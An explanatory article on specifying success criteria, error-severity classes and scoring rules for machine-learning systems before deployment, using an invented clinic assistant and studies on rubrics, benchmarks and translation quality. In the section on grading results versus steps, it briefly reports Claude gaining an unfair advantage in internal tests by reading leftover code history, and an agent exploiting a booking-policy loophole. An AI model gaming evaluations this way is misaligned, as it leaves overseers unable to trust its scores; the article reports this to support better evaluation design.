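# How to specify correct performance for a machine-learning system before deployment: success criteria, error severity and scoring

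## What a performance specification contains and how often one is written

A performance specification for a machine-learning system is a written statement of what the system must do, how to grade its outputs and what result is good enough. It has the same purpose as a requirements document for ordinary software, but it is harder to write. Someone who builds a payroll program can calculate any employee's correct pay by hand and compare it with the program's output. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, and people often use one because nobody can write down a rule for the right answer. There may also be many acceptable outputs, and errors can range from harmless to fatal.

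Suppose a clinic wants an assistant, built on a large language model, that drafts replies to patients' messages. A nurse reads each draft, corrects it if necessary and sends it. The clinic's manager asks the developers to make the assistant "draft good replies". A patient then requests a repeat prescription and mentions in the last line that his chest has felt tight since the morning. A draft that politely confirms the prescription reads well and does what he asked, but it misses a possible emergency. The developers also cannot tell from the manager's instruction whether a curt draft with the right dose is better than a warm one with the wrong opening hours. They don't know how many bad drafts the nurse can tolerate before the assistant takes more time than it saves, or whose judgement counts when the manager wants fewer appointments and the doctors want more.

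Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues found the same trouble in real teams when they interviewed 19 people who develop products on top of language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). One, who worked on legal documents, said the employer worried about invented facts, the engineers watched the technical settings, and the vendor and users each probably cared about something else. Another called a meeting to settle what the team was measuring and realized that "we were all talking about completely different things actually". That team ended up scoring the option its product managers rejected least, "groundedness", meaning whether an answer rests on the customer's own documents.

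### The parts of a specification

A full specification has six parts. The right-hand column shows what each might look like in the invented clinic.

| Part | What it settles | Invented clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Task and intended use | What goes in, what comes out and who acts on it | Draft a reply to one patient message; a nurse reads every draft before it goes out |
| Criteria | Checkable statements about a single output | "Tells the patient to call an ambulance" |
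| Severity classes | Categories of error by the harm they can do: minor, major or critical | A curt tone is minor; a missed emergency is critical |
| Scoring rule | How the grades on single criteria become one result | The share of drafts that meet every criterion |
| Graders | The people, programs or other models that apply the criteria | Nurses for medical content; a program for length |
| Acceptance bar | The result, fixed before testing, that the system must reach before anyone puts it to use | A minimum share of acceptable drafts and a maximum number of missed emergencies |

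A rubric is the set of criteria for one task, usually with a weight for each. Some teams store the whole specification in a form that a computer can run. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on the software development life cycle, describes requirements written as "golden" datasets, scoring rubrics and threshold rules, which developers keep under version control and rerun throughout the system's life.

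The vocabulary is not standard. Van der Maden and colleagues reserve "criterion" for a required level of performance, which is the acceptance bar in the table. They separate the decisions about what to evaluate, how to measure it and what level is acceptable. The distinction matters because a team that has made one of these decisions can easily believe it has made all three.

### Test sets and kinds of error

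A test set is a collection of inputs that the system did not see in training, which developers use to estimate how it will perform on new ones. Suppose the invented clinic takes 1,000 old messages, of which its doctors judge 50 to be urgent, and looks only at whether the assistant flags the urgent ones. It flags 60 messages, and 40 of those really are urgent. The other 20 are false positives, routine messages that it treated as urgent. The 10 urgent messages it passed over are false negatives. Two ratios describe the result:

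- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 40 / 60, or about 67%. This is the share of flags that were right.
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 40 / 50, or 80%. This is the share of urgent messages that the assistant caught.

The F1 score, which many teams report because it is a single number, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here about 0.73. Plain accuracy, the share of all messages sorted correctly, is 97%, but an assistant that never flagged anything would score 95%. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a skin-cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy: melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could come close. Accuracy also gives a false alarm and a missed cancer the same weight, which the paper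 argues is a judgement about harm, whether or not the person who chose the metric realised they were making it.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This score is called the reward.

### Why a score is only a stand-in

The clinic wants patients to get the right care and nurses to spend less time typing. A score measures how often, in a grader's opinion, drafts for old messages met a list of criteria. It can be a poor guide to what the clinic wants because the list omits something patients care about, next year's messages differ from last year's, or the grader is wrong. A quality such as "helpfulness" can also be measured in different ways, including a task-completion rate, a satisfaction score or an expert's rating, and van der Maden and colleagues note that each captures a different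 aspect and may miss others.

A system can also perform better than its score indicates. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test that the company's model Opus 4.5 failed under the test's rules, although it had found a loophole in the booking policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. The more common worry is that a system scores better than it performs, especially in training, where the reward can rise while accuracy falls.

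### One score, three uses

Teams use scores to train a model, to choose between versions of a system, and to decide whether to accept a system for use. A score that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

A score used in training has to separate outputs finely. If nine drafts out of ten get the same mark, the model has little to learn from, even if the mark is fair. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, finds that different training methods need different things from an evaluator. Some need it to rank outputs consistently and to give clearly different scores to outputs of different quality. A single figure for how well the evaluator agrees with the truth can hide a serious weakness in the property that a training method needs.

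For choosing between versions, only the order has to be right. A grader who marks every draft five points too low does no damage to the comparison. Chance does, if the test set is small. When a system passes a share p of n test cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a pass rate near one half, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, puts this at 16.3 percentage points either way for 36 cases, 9.8 for 100, 4.4 for 500 and 3.1 for 1,000. It treats 500 as the least that will do for picking a version. With fewer, a team gets a clean-looking ranking that is mostly luck. (Running both versions on the same cases usually helps, since hard cases then count against both.)

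Acceptance depends on the score itself, so a grader who is five points too harsh distorts the decision. The score a system needs depends on its intended use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year. They reason that a melanoma detector that replaced those check-ups would have to outperform the dermatologists, while one that only supplemented visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable at a lower level of performance. They add that machine-learning research mostly compares models with one another, which gives little help with this decision. Anthropic makes a related distinction between tests of what a system can newly do, where the pass rate should start low and 60% would be encouraging, and tests that it can still do its old tasks, where the rate should be close to 100% and 60% would be alarming.

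Teams often compute a score without deciding how they would act on it. One practitioner whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed asked coworkers what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, and the best answer was to watch for trends. The practitioner said that "no one answers" when asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores.

### How much teams write down

The most detailed evidence on this comes from Brazil, where a team built a classifier to sort citizens' proposals by theme. The proposals came from the national platform for public participation, which holds over 60,000 of them. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) traced the project from January 2025 to March 2026. They gathered 43 artifacts, including code changes, notebooks, presentations and meeting notes, and interviewed six participants. The project had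 no written specification, so they reconstructed one from the artifacts. They included any condition the classifier had to satisfy for people to accept, integrate or use it, and the criteria by which people judged it.

They arrived at 95 requirements and criteria, of which the team had formalized 38 (40%). The proportion was highest for what the classifier should do (13 of 21 functional requirements) and much lower for how to assess it (6 of 22 evaluation criteria). The team had written down none of the 17 criteria for what would make the project worthwhile. The 40% figure is generous, because an explicit line in an issue tracker or a meeting note counted as formalized. The interviews turned up another 21 items, and counting those as unwritten would lower the share to about a third.

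Because of these gaps, a list of categories went through several people and seemed nearly finished before it drew the response "that's not at all what I want". The team then resorted to an official government vocabulary, which the director of the body that had requested the work considered merely the best one available. At one point the product side expected three categories with scores for each proposal and received one. The participants also never agreed on a threshold for acceptance. One had expected "a high hit rate" but conceded that "we hadn't defined what that would be". Another observed that showing people the F1 score did not tell them what the result meant. Domain experts read a sample and found it "still very far off", but did not define how close it had to be.

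A single case cannot show how common any of this is. The lead author was also an engineer on the team, conducted all the interviews and did most of the analysis. Another researcher might have split the same material into 70 requirements or 120, which would change the percentage. The documents also contain little from the government's side. But the lead author's position on the team gave the researchers access to every artifact, and a questionnaire would have been unlikely to uncover 57 conditions that nobody had recorded as conditions. The study is good evidence that a team can build a classifier and repeatedly measure it for over a year without anyone deciding what would count as success, and it describes in some detail how this happens. Ferreira and colleagues expect the lesson to apply to public projects in similar circumstances, such as having no product owner and depending on someone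 else's infrastructure.

Surveys offer only indirect evidence of how often specifications are written, because their questions are about evaluation practice rather than documents. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 27 AI product companies, a little over half of those invited, all connected with one startup accelerator. Seven (25.9%) had no explicit evaluation criteria. Nine relied only on a small set of good examples and manual inspection, and three had structured test sets with automated pipelines. Seventeen had low confidence that a new version of their product was better than the last, and two had none.

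Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents (systems in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks) that were already in production or on trial with real users. Of the 20 teams they studied closely, 15 evaluated without a curated set of tasks and expected outputs. In their wider survey, 26% reported having no meaningful baseline for comparison, and 74% relied on people to check outputs, although only 31 respondents answered the question about checking. These figures don't directly measure how many teams lack a specification, because a team without a test set may still have good written criteria that experts apply by hand, but they make the Brazilian project seem less unusual.

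### Before or after the first outputs

Anthropic comes close to recommending that teams write the specification first. Two engineers can read the same brief and disagree about how the system should treat an unusual case, and writing test tasks exposes the disagreement. Anthropic suggests starting with as few as 20 to 50 simple tasks, and warns that teams that wait find themselves "reverse-engineering success criteria from a live system". Another reason to write the specification first is that a team that chooses its acceptance bar after seeing the result can always set it just below that result.

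Husain and Shankar (2025) answer the title question of *Should I practice eval-driven development?* with "Generally no". They argue that language models can fail in endless ways and that "you can't anticipate what will break." In their view, a team that writes tests for imagined errors wastes effort on measures unrelated to quality, and should instead read outputs first and write tests for the errors it finds. The Brazilian project supports one part of their argument, because people who could not say in advance what a useful category was could reject a bad one on sight.

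Neither piece compares teams that specified early with teams that waited, so both rest on experience and argument. They also disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic wants the first tasks to come from real failures, so somebody must already have looked at outputs. Husain and Shankar allow a test to be written in advance when the team knows exactly what it wants, such as a rule never to mention competitors. The doctors in the invented clinic know before the first draft exists that missing an emergency is critical, but they can't predict errors such as the assistant offering appointments on days when the clinic is closed.

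Looking at outputs first can also tie the criteria too closely to the particular outputs people happen to see. Developers in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) and participants in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) refined their criteria as they worked through outputs. It is unclear how much these changes reflected a better understanding of the task and how much they were a reaction to those particular outputs.

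## Writing criteria that say what counts as a correct output

Published procedures for writing criteria differ mainly in where they begin. GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines* start with acceptance criteria and then turn to graders and test data. Chrome for Developers' *Design your evaluations* starts with a list of the faulty outputs the team expects. A sensible order combines the two approaches. The team states the intended use, collects real cases and failures, chooses the unit to grade, and writes checkable criteria. Because the first draft of the criteria is usually wrong, the team then writes a reference answer (an output it knows to be acceptable), has two experts independently judge some outputs, and revises the criteria.

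### One patient message from start to finish

The invented clinic has already settled the intended use, in which a nurse checks every draft before it goes out. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of templates for documenting how people use language models as graders, recommends considering at this stage what a perfect outcome would look like. For the clinic, a patient with an emergency calls an ambulance, and everyone else gets an accurate reply that the nurse can send with few changes. This gives some guidance on which errors matter more. A nurse will quickly fix a spelling mistake, but at the end of a shift she could approve a well-written reply that fails to address an emergency.

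The next step is to collect cases. Anthropic suggests starting with whatever the developers already check by hand, then going through bug reports and support requests in order of their effect on users. The clinic can use its 1,000 old messages, and its nurses remember the cases that nearly went wrong, including the man with the tight chest who asked for a repeat prescription.

The unit to grade could be a single field (the dose), the whole reply, or the finished job (the patient has his prescription). For an agent that acts on its own, Anthropic distinguishes between the agent saying it has booked a flight and a reservation existing in the airline's database, and only the reservation is the finished job. The choice of unit can greatly change the result. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a spreadsheet benchmark whose median task has 142 cells to get right and 6,374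 to leave alone. The benchmark's checker passes a workbook only if every target cell matches and almost nothing else has changed. It failed 42.6% of the 331 workbooks in which at least 95% of the target cells were right. The clinic grades the whole reply because that is what the nurse sends.

The doctors' first criterion is "Deals appropriately with urgent symptoms". Everyone in the room can agree with that and then disagree about the drafts. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026) gives a similar example from programming, "proper error handling", and replaces it with a statement of which errors the program must retry and which it must report. It also recommends writing down, for each check, what passes, what fails and when to skip the check because it doesn't apply. The clinic's criterion goes through three versions:

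| Version | Wording | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Deals appropriately with urgent symptoms" | Nobody has defined "appropriately" or "urgent" |
| 2 | "Tells the patient to call an ambulance"; skip if the message reports no current symptom on the clinic's emergency list | Doctors disagree about "call an ambulance if it gets worse" |
| 3 | "Tells the patient to call an ambulance now, without conditions and before any other business"; same skip rule | None found so far |

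The emergency list matters most when the grader is a language model. Microsoft points out that such a grader probably has the same knowledge gaps as the model it grades. If a criterion uses a word like "correctly", the grader will rely on its own incomplete knowledge and pass faulty work. A model that drafts the criteria can have the same gaps. In Hasanbeig and colleagues' tests, a model that was given only the task and the starting workbook wrote rubrics that passed 42.6% of 312 wrong outputs. Rubrics from their own system passed 29.5%, but that system was also given the differences between the starting and reference workbooks, so part of its advantage came from better information. A model can save the doctors some typing by drafting the criteria, but a doctor still has to read the draft.

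A program can check some criteria without any judgement. Chrome for Developers describes an application that generates a slogan and a colour scheme for a company. A program checks that the slogan has no more than six words and that the text stands out against the background, and a language model judges whether the slogan suits the brand. In the clinic, a program can check a reply's length and whether the telephone number in it is the clinic's.

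Now somebody writes a reference answer to the man's message:

> Please call an ambulance now. Chest tightness that has lasted since this morning needs urgent assessment, even if it feels mild. Do not drive yourself to hospital. We will deal with your repeat prescription separately.

Anthropic recommends writing a reference answer for each task because it proves that the task is possible and tests the graders. This reference answer fails the length check because it has 35 words and the check rejects anything under 50, a limit that somebody chose with routine replies in mind. Without the reference answer, the clinic would have marked down its best emergency replies for being too short.

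Then two doctors grade the same 20 drafts without conferring. Anthropic's standard is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict, and should be able to pass the task themselves. The doctors disagree about three drafts, all of which tell the patient to call an ambulance if the tightness gets worse. The second version of the criterion could be read either way, so they write a third. Twenty drafts can reveal unclear wording but are too few to measure how often the doctors agree. Sometimes the doctors will disagree about medicine rather than wording, which no rewording can fix, and the clinic will have to decide whose opinion settles it.

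### Grading the result or the steps

Anthropic advises teams to grade what an agent produced, not the path it took. Developers are often tempted to check that an agent used particular tools in a particular order, but this check fails any agent that finds a valid route they didn't think of. The flight-booking test that Opus 4.5 failed is a related but less clear case, because an airline might well count using a loophole in its policy as a failure. Whether the grader was wrong depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve, so developers need to define the intended use before writing the criteria.

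*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence against grading results alone. The study had 16 AI systems carry out 750 clinical audits each. In one kind of audit, the system has to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It must find the patient's baseline creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), the time of the scan and the later readings, check whether the patient was on dialysis, apply the clinical standard and cite its evidence. It then gives one of four verdicts: yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". "Yes" is correct in 46.9% of the 750 cases, so a system can often be right without doing this work.

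Of the 12,000 runs, 21.9% had a disqualifying process defect. The rate ranged from 12.7% for GPT-5.5 to 30.0% for Kimi-K2.7-Code. Many of these runs ended in the correct verdict, so the systems' success rates fell by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points when Chatrath and colleagues required a sound process as well as a correct verdict.

They also calculated the review burden, which is the share of audits a clinician would have to check for the combined system to reach a given reliability, assuming that clinicians correctly resolve 90% of the cases they review. Averaged over all the systems and a range of reliability targets, the burden rose from 53.0% to 69.8% when process defects counted as failures. At a reliability target of 76%, the burden for two of Google's Gemini Flash models rose from about 38% to 100%, so these models would save clinicians no reviewing.

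We can't tell from these numbers whether the defects would have hurt anyone, because the dataset has only one yes-or-no mark per run, which doesn't separate a dangerous shortcut from a lesser lapse. A stricter definition of success was likely to require more review, but the increase is large. A hospital that planned its staffing from verdicts alone would need nearly a third more review than it expected if it later decided that the process mattered too.

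Two examples in Anthropic's own guide support checking some of the steps a system takes. In its sample customer-refund task, one grader checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left over from earlier attempts, which a grader that checked only the finished code could have missed.

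So the real disagreement is fairly small. A step needs its own criterion if skipping it would be a failure even when the result is correct. The invented clinic requires the assistant to look up a patient's allergies before it names a drug, because a draft written without that check could name a safe drug only by luck. The assistant may open the allergy list before or after the list of current medicines. Chatrath and colleagues add that a process requirement must rest on something observable, such as a retrieved record, not on unrecorded reasoning.

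### One right answer or several

Comparing every output with a reference answer works for a dose, but it works badly when the same answer can take several forms. This can happen even with numbers. One grader that Anthropic describes rejected "96.12" because it was checking for "96.124991…". Hasanbeig and colleagues found a subtler case in a financial model of a company buyout, where the task was to replace typed-in numbers with formulas. One system linked a cell to another cell that held the same value, 0.053, which is a reasonable way to do it. The benchmark's checker failed the whole task because that cell and some others no longer matched the reference workbook.

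Chrome for Developers accepts that there is no perfect slogan or colour scheme, and gives the grader guidelines instead of an ideal output. The grader checks whether the colours suit the product and whether they clash with a customer request such as "discreet". Most real outputs have some parts with one correct answer and others with many acceptable ones. A reply about a prescription, for example, has one correct dose but can be phrased in many ways, so the clinic writes an exact criterion for the dose and leaves the phrasing open.

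The reference answer can also be wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues looked for tasks where attempts by three different families of models exposed faults in a rubric. AI reviewers then audited 19 such tasks and judged the reference wrong in 11. These tasks already looked suspicious, so the rate across the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But when several unrelated systems give the same "wrong" answer, it is worth checking the reference before marking the answer as an error.

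### Cases where the system should not act

Anthropic's tests for web search in its chat assistant included both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. A team that tests only the first kind can end up with an assistant that searches for nearly everything.

The invented clinic could easily make this mistake. If it tests only the 50 urgent messages, an assistant that tells every patient to call an ambulance will pass all of them. Adding the 950 routine messages doesn't help alone, because the skip rule excludes them from the ambulance criterion. The clinic also needs a second criterion, "Does not tell the patient to call an ambulance when the message reports no current emergency symptom", and some messages that are hard to tell apart from emergencies. One might come from a woman who had chest pain last winter, learned that it was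 a strained muscle, and now wants a copy of the hospital's letter. Microsoft advises skipping a check only when a verdict would be meaningless, not when it would be difficult to reach.

"Not acting" can also mean declining to give a definite answer. In 150 of Chatrath and colleagues' 750 audits, the correct verdict was that the record lacked the necessary data or that the case was medically ambiguous. Testing without such cases would not reveal the errors of a system that always answers yes or no.

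### Requirements the system cannot see

A system should not fail for breaking a rule that nobody gave it. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which found that the instructions could require a script without specifying where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location. The evaluation organisation METR found a worse problem in several tasks in its own benchmark, where the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions were marked down and did worse than models that ignored the stated goal. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is probably broken.

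Microsoft warns against the opposite mistake of pasting the rubric into the prompt. The model then writes to the rubric, and the test measures how well it can follow one. The two pieces of advice are compatible. The clinic's standing instructions should contain every requirement, including the emergency list, because the assistant will have those instructions in real use. The test should not add a note that a message contains an emergency, because no patient will supply one.

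Faults like these can add up to a large error. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. Anthropic reports that a researcher then found over-strict grading, ambiguous instructions and tasks with random elements that no one could reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after repairs and with a less constrained scaffold (the software that runs a model and gives it tools).

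Better criteria explain only part of the rise. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, the page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42.22% with the original scaffold, and the page for *Claude Code* lists 77.78% for the same model with the new one. If the second figure predates the manual corrections, as seems likely, the scaffold accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement and the corrections for the rest. The maintainers' note on *CORE-Bench Hard* also credits both, and mentions only "a few grading errors". Even so, the corrections added some 17 points, slightly more than the gap between Opus 4.5 and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 on the new scaffold, so the grading alone could have misled a buyer who compared the two models by their scores.

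### How criteria change during grading

The clinic's doctors changed their ambulance criterion after reading drafts. Such changes are normal, and Shreya Shankar and colleagues named them "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners write checks for a model that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. The participants discovered their criteria by grading outputs, even though they needed criteria to grade them.

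The drift took two forms. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of these two also mentioned twice having given a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

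Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, found much the same thing with 12 people who had used language models as graders. Each spent 25 minutes adjusting a model's scores on a task such as ranking patients by urgency or screening job applicants. Participants worked out their criteria gradually as they looked at outputs, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" The two studies share several authors, both were small, and the sessions were short. They are convincing evidence that criteria change, but they don't show whether the later criteria were better.

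The proper-noun case shows why that is hard to judge. The participants loosened their criterion because the model kept failing it, which looks like cheating. But the model's instructions asked for well-known entities and never mentioned proper nouns, so the original criterion may have been too strict and the participants may have been right to loosen it.

*RubricArmor* (2026), a method for improving rubrics automatically, uses a reviewing model to check revised criteria. The model approves a revision only if the new criterion catches a confirmed fault, has a basis in the task and does not exclude valid answers. Changing a verdict is not enough. People can apply the same test by asking what in the task justifies each revision, and not accepting "because the system does it this way" as an answer.

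### Revising without favouring one system

A team that revises its criteria while reading one system's outputs will tend to notice that system's faults and get used to its usual behavior. Hasanbeig and colleagues try to avoid this by comparing several different attempts at the same task. In their example, a user asks for a column of totals on one sheet of a workbook, with the other sheets left unchanged. One attempt uses formulas, and another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, which will go out of date when the data change. A third uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet. The rubric requires a column called "Total", correct sums and no modification of other sheets. Under this rubric, the first two attempts get the same marks, and it is unclear whether restyling a heading counts as a modification. Both problems are easy to overlook without comparing the attempts.

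They look for four faults in a criterion or a rubric:

- It is unfair if it fails attempts that do what the user asked.
- It is incomplete if attempts differ in some important way that no criterion covers.
- It does not discriminate if every attempt gets the same verdict.
- It is uncheckable if the grader cannot base a verdict on the evidence.

A criterion that gives every output the same result may be a poor one, but it isn't necessarily. In the invented clinic, the doctors should keep the criterion that a draft must tell the man with the tight chest to call an ambulance, even if every draft does so.

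Variety among the attempts seems to help. When Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired rubrics using attempts from three families of models, the repaired rubrics covered 48.6% of the corrections that the benchmark required, up from 38.5%. Repairs based on a single model's attempt brought no such gain. But when AI reviewers audited 19 repairs, they rated 11 as improvements, 4 as neutral and 4 as harmful. One way repairs did harm was by accepting a mistake that all three systems had made. The researchers also tested the repairs on the same outputs they used to make them, so they don't claim the gain would carry over to new ones. The clinic can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by mixing in replies that its nurses wrote before the assistant existed, and by hiding who or what wrote each reply.

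A team has to stop revising its criteria before the final test. Chatrath and colleagues split their 750 cases at random into two halves. They used the first half to choose the rule for sending audits to a clinician, then froze the rule and tested it on the second. A system that fails on the second half must not be adjusted and retested on the same cases. The same applies to criteria, because a team that rewrites a criterion after reading the test outputs is fitting it to those outputs. The invented clinic therefore sets aside 500 of its messages before the doctors read any drafts. It keeps all of a patient's messages in the same half, since people often write about the same problem twice. While working on the other 500, the doctors can change the criteria as often as they like, as long as they regrade every earlier draft after each change. They then freeze the criteria and run the final test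 on the 500 messages they set aside.

Faults will still turn up afterwards, as they did in CORE-Bench. Microsoft recommends treating a changed rubric as a new measuring instrument, with its own version number and no direct comparison with old scores. Chatrath and colleagues allow a team to regrade saved runs under new criteria if the saved record contains everything the new criteria refer to; otherwise the team has to run the system again. A team that rechecks only the failures of the system it hopes to deploy can raise that system's score but never lower it. Suppose the clinic's doctors realise after the final test that their emergency list left out sudden loss of vision. They should add it, regrade every system's drafts, including those that passed, and base their decision on messages that nobody has used yet.

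## Sorting errors by the harm they do

A criterion shows whether a draft is wrong, but not how much the mistake matters. If 20 of the invented clinic's 500 test drafts fail, the doctors still need to know whether 20 patients would get a curt reply or go without an ambulance.

Anthropic's guidance on success criteria gives the example of a program that sorts Twitter posts by sentiment, with a target that 90% of its errors cause inconvenience rather than being "egregious". Anthropic adds in a footnote that a real team would also have to define "inconvenience" and "egregious". Without definitions, two reviewers could read the same errors and put the figure at 95% and 70% without either being wrong.

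The target has another flaw that definitions wouldn't fix, which is that it measures a share of errors rather than of outputs. Suppose the clinic's assistant makes 100 errors, of which 10 are egregious, so that it just meets the target. The developers then fix 50 of the harmless ones. Now only 80% of the remaining errors are harmless, so the assistant fails the target even though it has improved. Average severity has the same weakness. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, one system made about 32 errors per case and another about 20, but the average severity of an error was nearly the same (0.61 and 0.53). The study covered only five cases, so the difference in counts may be partly due to chance, but an average per error would also hide a real difference. The clinic instead counts the errors in each class per 100 drafts.

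### Building the classes

The doctors list the errors they have seen in drafts, and any others they can think of. For each one, they write down what would happen if the nurse approved the draft and the patient acted on it. They need this step because the label "wrong dose" isn't enough to determine severity. A patient may bleed to death if a draft multiplies her dose of a blood thinner by ten, but she will only have slightly drier skin if it says to use a moisturising cream twice a day instead of three times. The doctors then group the errors by consequence and add to each group an example that could easily have gone into another.

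| Class | Definition | Clear example | Boundary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The patient gets the right care at the right time, but the reply is annoying or careless | A curt tone | Wrong opening hours for a patient who wants to drop off a form; the wasted trip delays no care |
| Major | The patient gets wrong, late or needless care, and any harm is temporary and needs no emergency treatment | Confirming a prescription that nobody has issued, so that the patient goes two days without hay-fever tablets | Telling a patient with no urgent symptoms to call an ambulance; it looks cautious, but it is needless care |
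| Critical | The error could lead to death, permanent harm or emergency treatment | Ignoring the tight chest in a prescription request | "Call an ambulance if it gets worse"; the patient may wait at home |

The phrase "could lead to" needs a minimum probability, because almost any error could lead to a death through some unlikely chain of events. The invented clinic counts a consequence only if its doctors would expect it in at least one in 100 patients who received such a reply. That threshold is a guess, but it spares the clinic from arguing about whether a rude reply might make a patient avoid doctors permanently.

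The harm an error does depends on the situation. Wrong opening hours are a nuisance to someone asking about a form, but they could be critical for someone who runs out of insulin on Saturday. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes five classes, from C0 for cosmetic errors to C4 for errors that are critical to safety, compliance or the law. A wrong date is C2 in a search index and C4 when it determines a filing deadline. Lonkar wants teams to assign these classes before they evaluate the system. At the clinic, the doctors would therefore read each test message and note what harm an error could do before they see any drafts. A fixed table that assigns a class to each error type would be quicker, but it would misclassify errors on messages like the one about insulin.

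### Marking errors in translations

One of the most detailed schemes for classifying errors is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which two European research projects developed for translation between 2012 and 2018. A reviewer highlights each error in a translation and gives it a type and a severity. The main types are accuracy (which includes omissions), fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats.

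Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, defined a major error as one that may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A reader would notice a minor error without being misled, and reviewers use "neutral" to record their personal preferences. They left out the "critical" class that many versions of MQM include, because what counts as critical depends on what the translation is for, and they expected reviewers of general text to judge that subjectively. The clinic knows what its replies are for, so it has less reason to leave the class out.

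When professional translators marked the errors in translations from WMT, a yearly machine-translation competition, the rankings changed a lot. The organisers' original Chinese-to-English evaluation included one human translation and ranked it last of nine. The professionals ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation. In English to German, a deliberately free human translation rose from last of ten to third, ahead of every machine translation.

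Much of this correction seems to come from hiring professional raters who could see the errors, rather than from error marking itself. The original evaluation had relied on crowd workers for Chinese to English, and on a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. When Freitag and colleagues asked a separate group of professionals for a simple rating from 0 to 6, the resulting rankings mostly agreed with the MQM ones. Error marking did help to explain the ranking, because major errors alone gave almost the same order as the full score, and most of them were mistranslations.

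Current practice turns the marks into penalty points. According to *Preliminary Stage*, part of a tutorial on MQM, a neutral error costs 0 points by default, a minor one 1, a major one 5 and one in the top class 25. (Researchers often use a shorter scale. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, count 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation.) A team can also give some types of error extra weight:

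Penalty = sum of (number of errors × severity points × weight of the error type)

The example in *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), a later part of the tutorial, has ten minor errors of ordinary weight and two major errors of a type that counts double. A minor error is worth 1 point and a major error 5, before weighting, so the penalty is 10 × 1 × 1 + 2 × 5 × 2 = 30 points. If the text has 1,500 words, that is 20 points per 1,000 words, and the raw score is 100 × (1 − 30/1,500) = 98.

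A score of 98 sounds excellent, but nearly every decent translation scores close to 100 on this scale. The tutorial therefore also describes a calibrated score, which stretches the scale so that the largest acceptable penalty falls exactly on the pass mark. If a client accepts 10 points per 1,000 words and sets the pass mark at 90, the calculation is:

Calibrated score = 100 − 20 × (100 − 90)/10 = 80

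The same translation now fails clearly.

The clinic can use the same severity classes, but it can't divide the penalty by the length of the reply. According to the tutorial, samples of under 250 words are too short for this kind of scoring. A single major error in a 50-word reply would result in a penalty of 100 points per 1,000 words. A missed emergency is also just as dangerous in a long reply as in a short one.

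Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, argue that classing errors only as major or minor is too coarse now that machines translate well. They had professional translators rate English-to-Russian translations on a five-level scale, without time pressure. The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds in the standard WMT evaluation, and found about seven times as many errors. When the results were converted into MQM points, the human translation fell from first place to third. More than a quarter of the errors were rated at the middle level, which suggests that a two-way choice forces some awkward decisions. But a comparison group of less specialised raters, who used the old two-way split and took about two and a half minutes per passage, still found five times as many errors as the standard evaluation,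 so most of the increase came from the raters' time and skill rather than the new scale.

### Harm scales in medicine

Hospitals often classify medication errors with an index from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022). The index has nine categories in four groups.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| No error | A: circumstances that could cause an error |
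| Error, no harm | B: the error did not reach the patient; C: it reached the patient and did no harm; D: the patient needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| Error, harm | E: temporary harm that needed treatment; F: temporary harm that needed a hospital stay; G: permanent harm; H: the patient needed intervention to stay alive |
| Error, death | I: the error may have contributed to or caused the patient's death |

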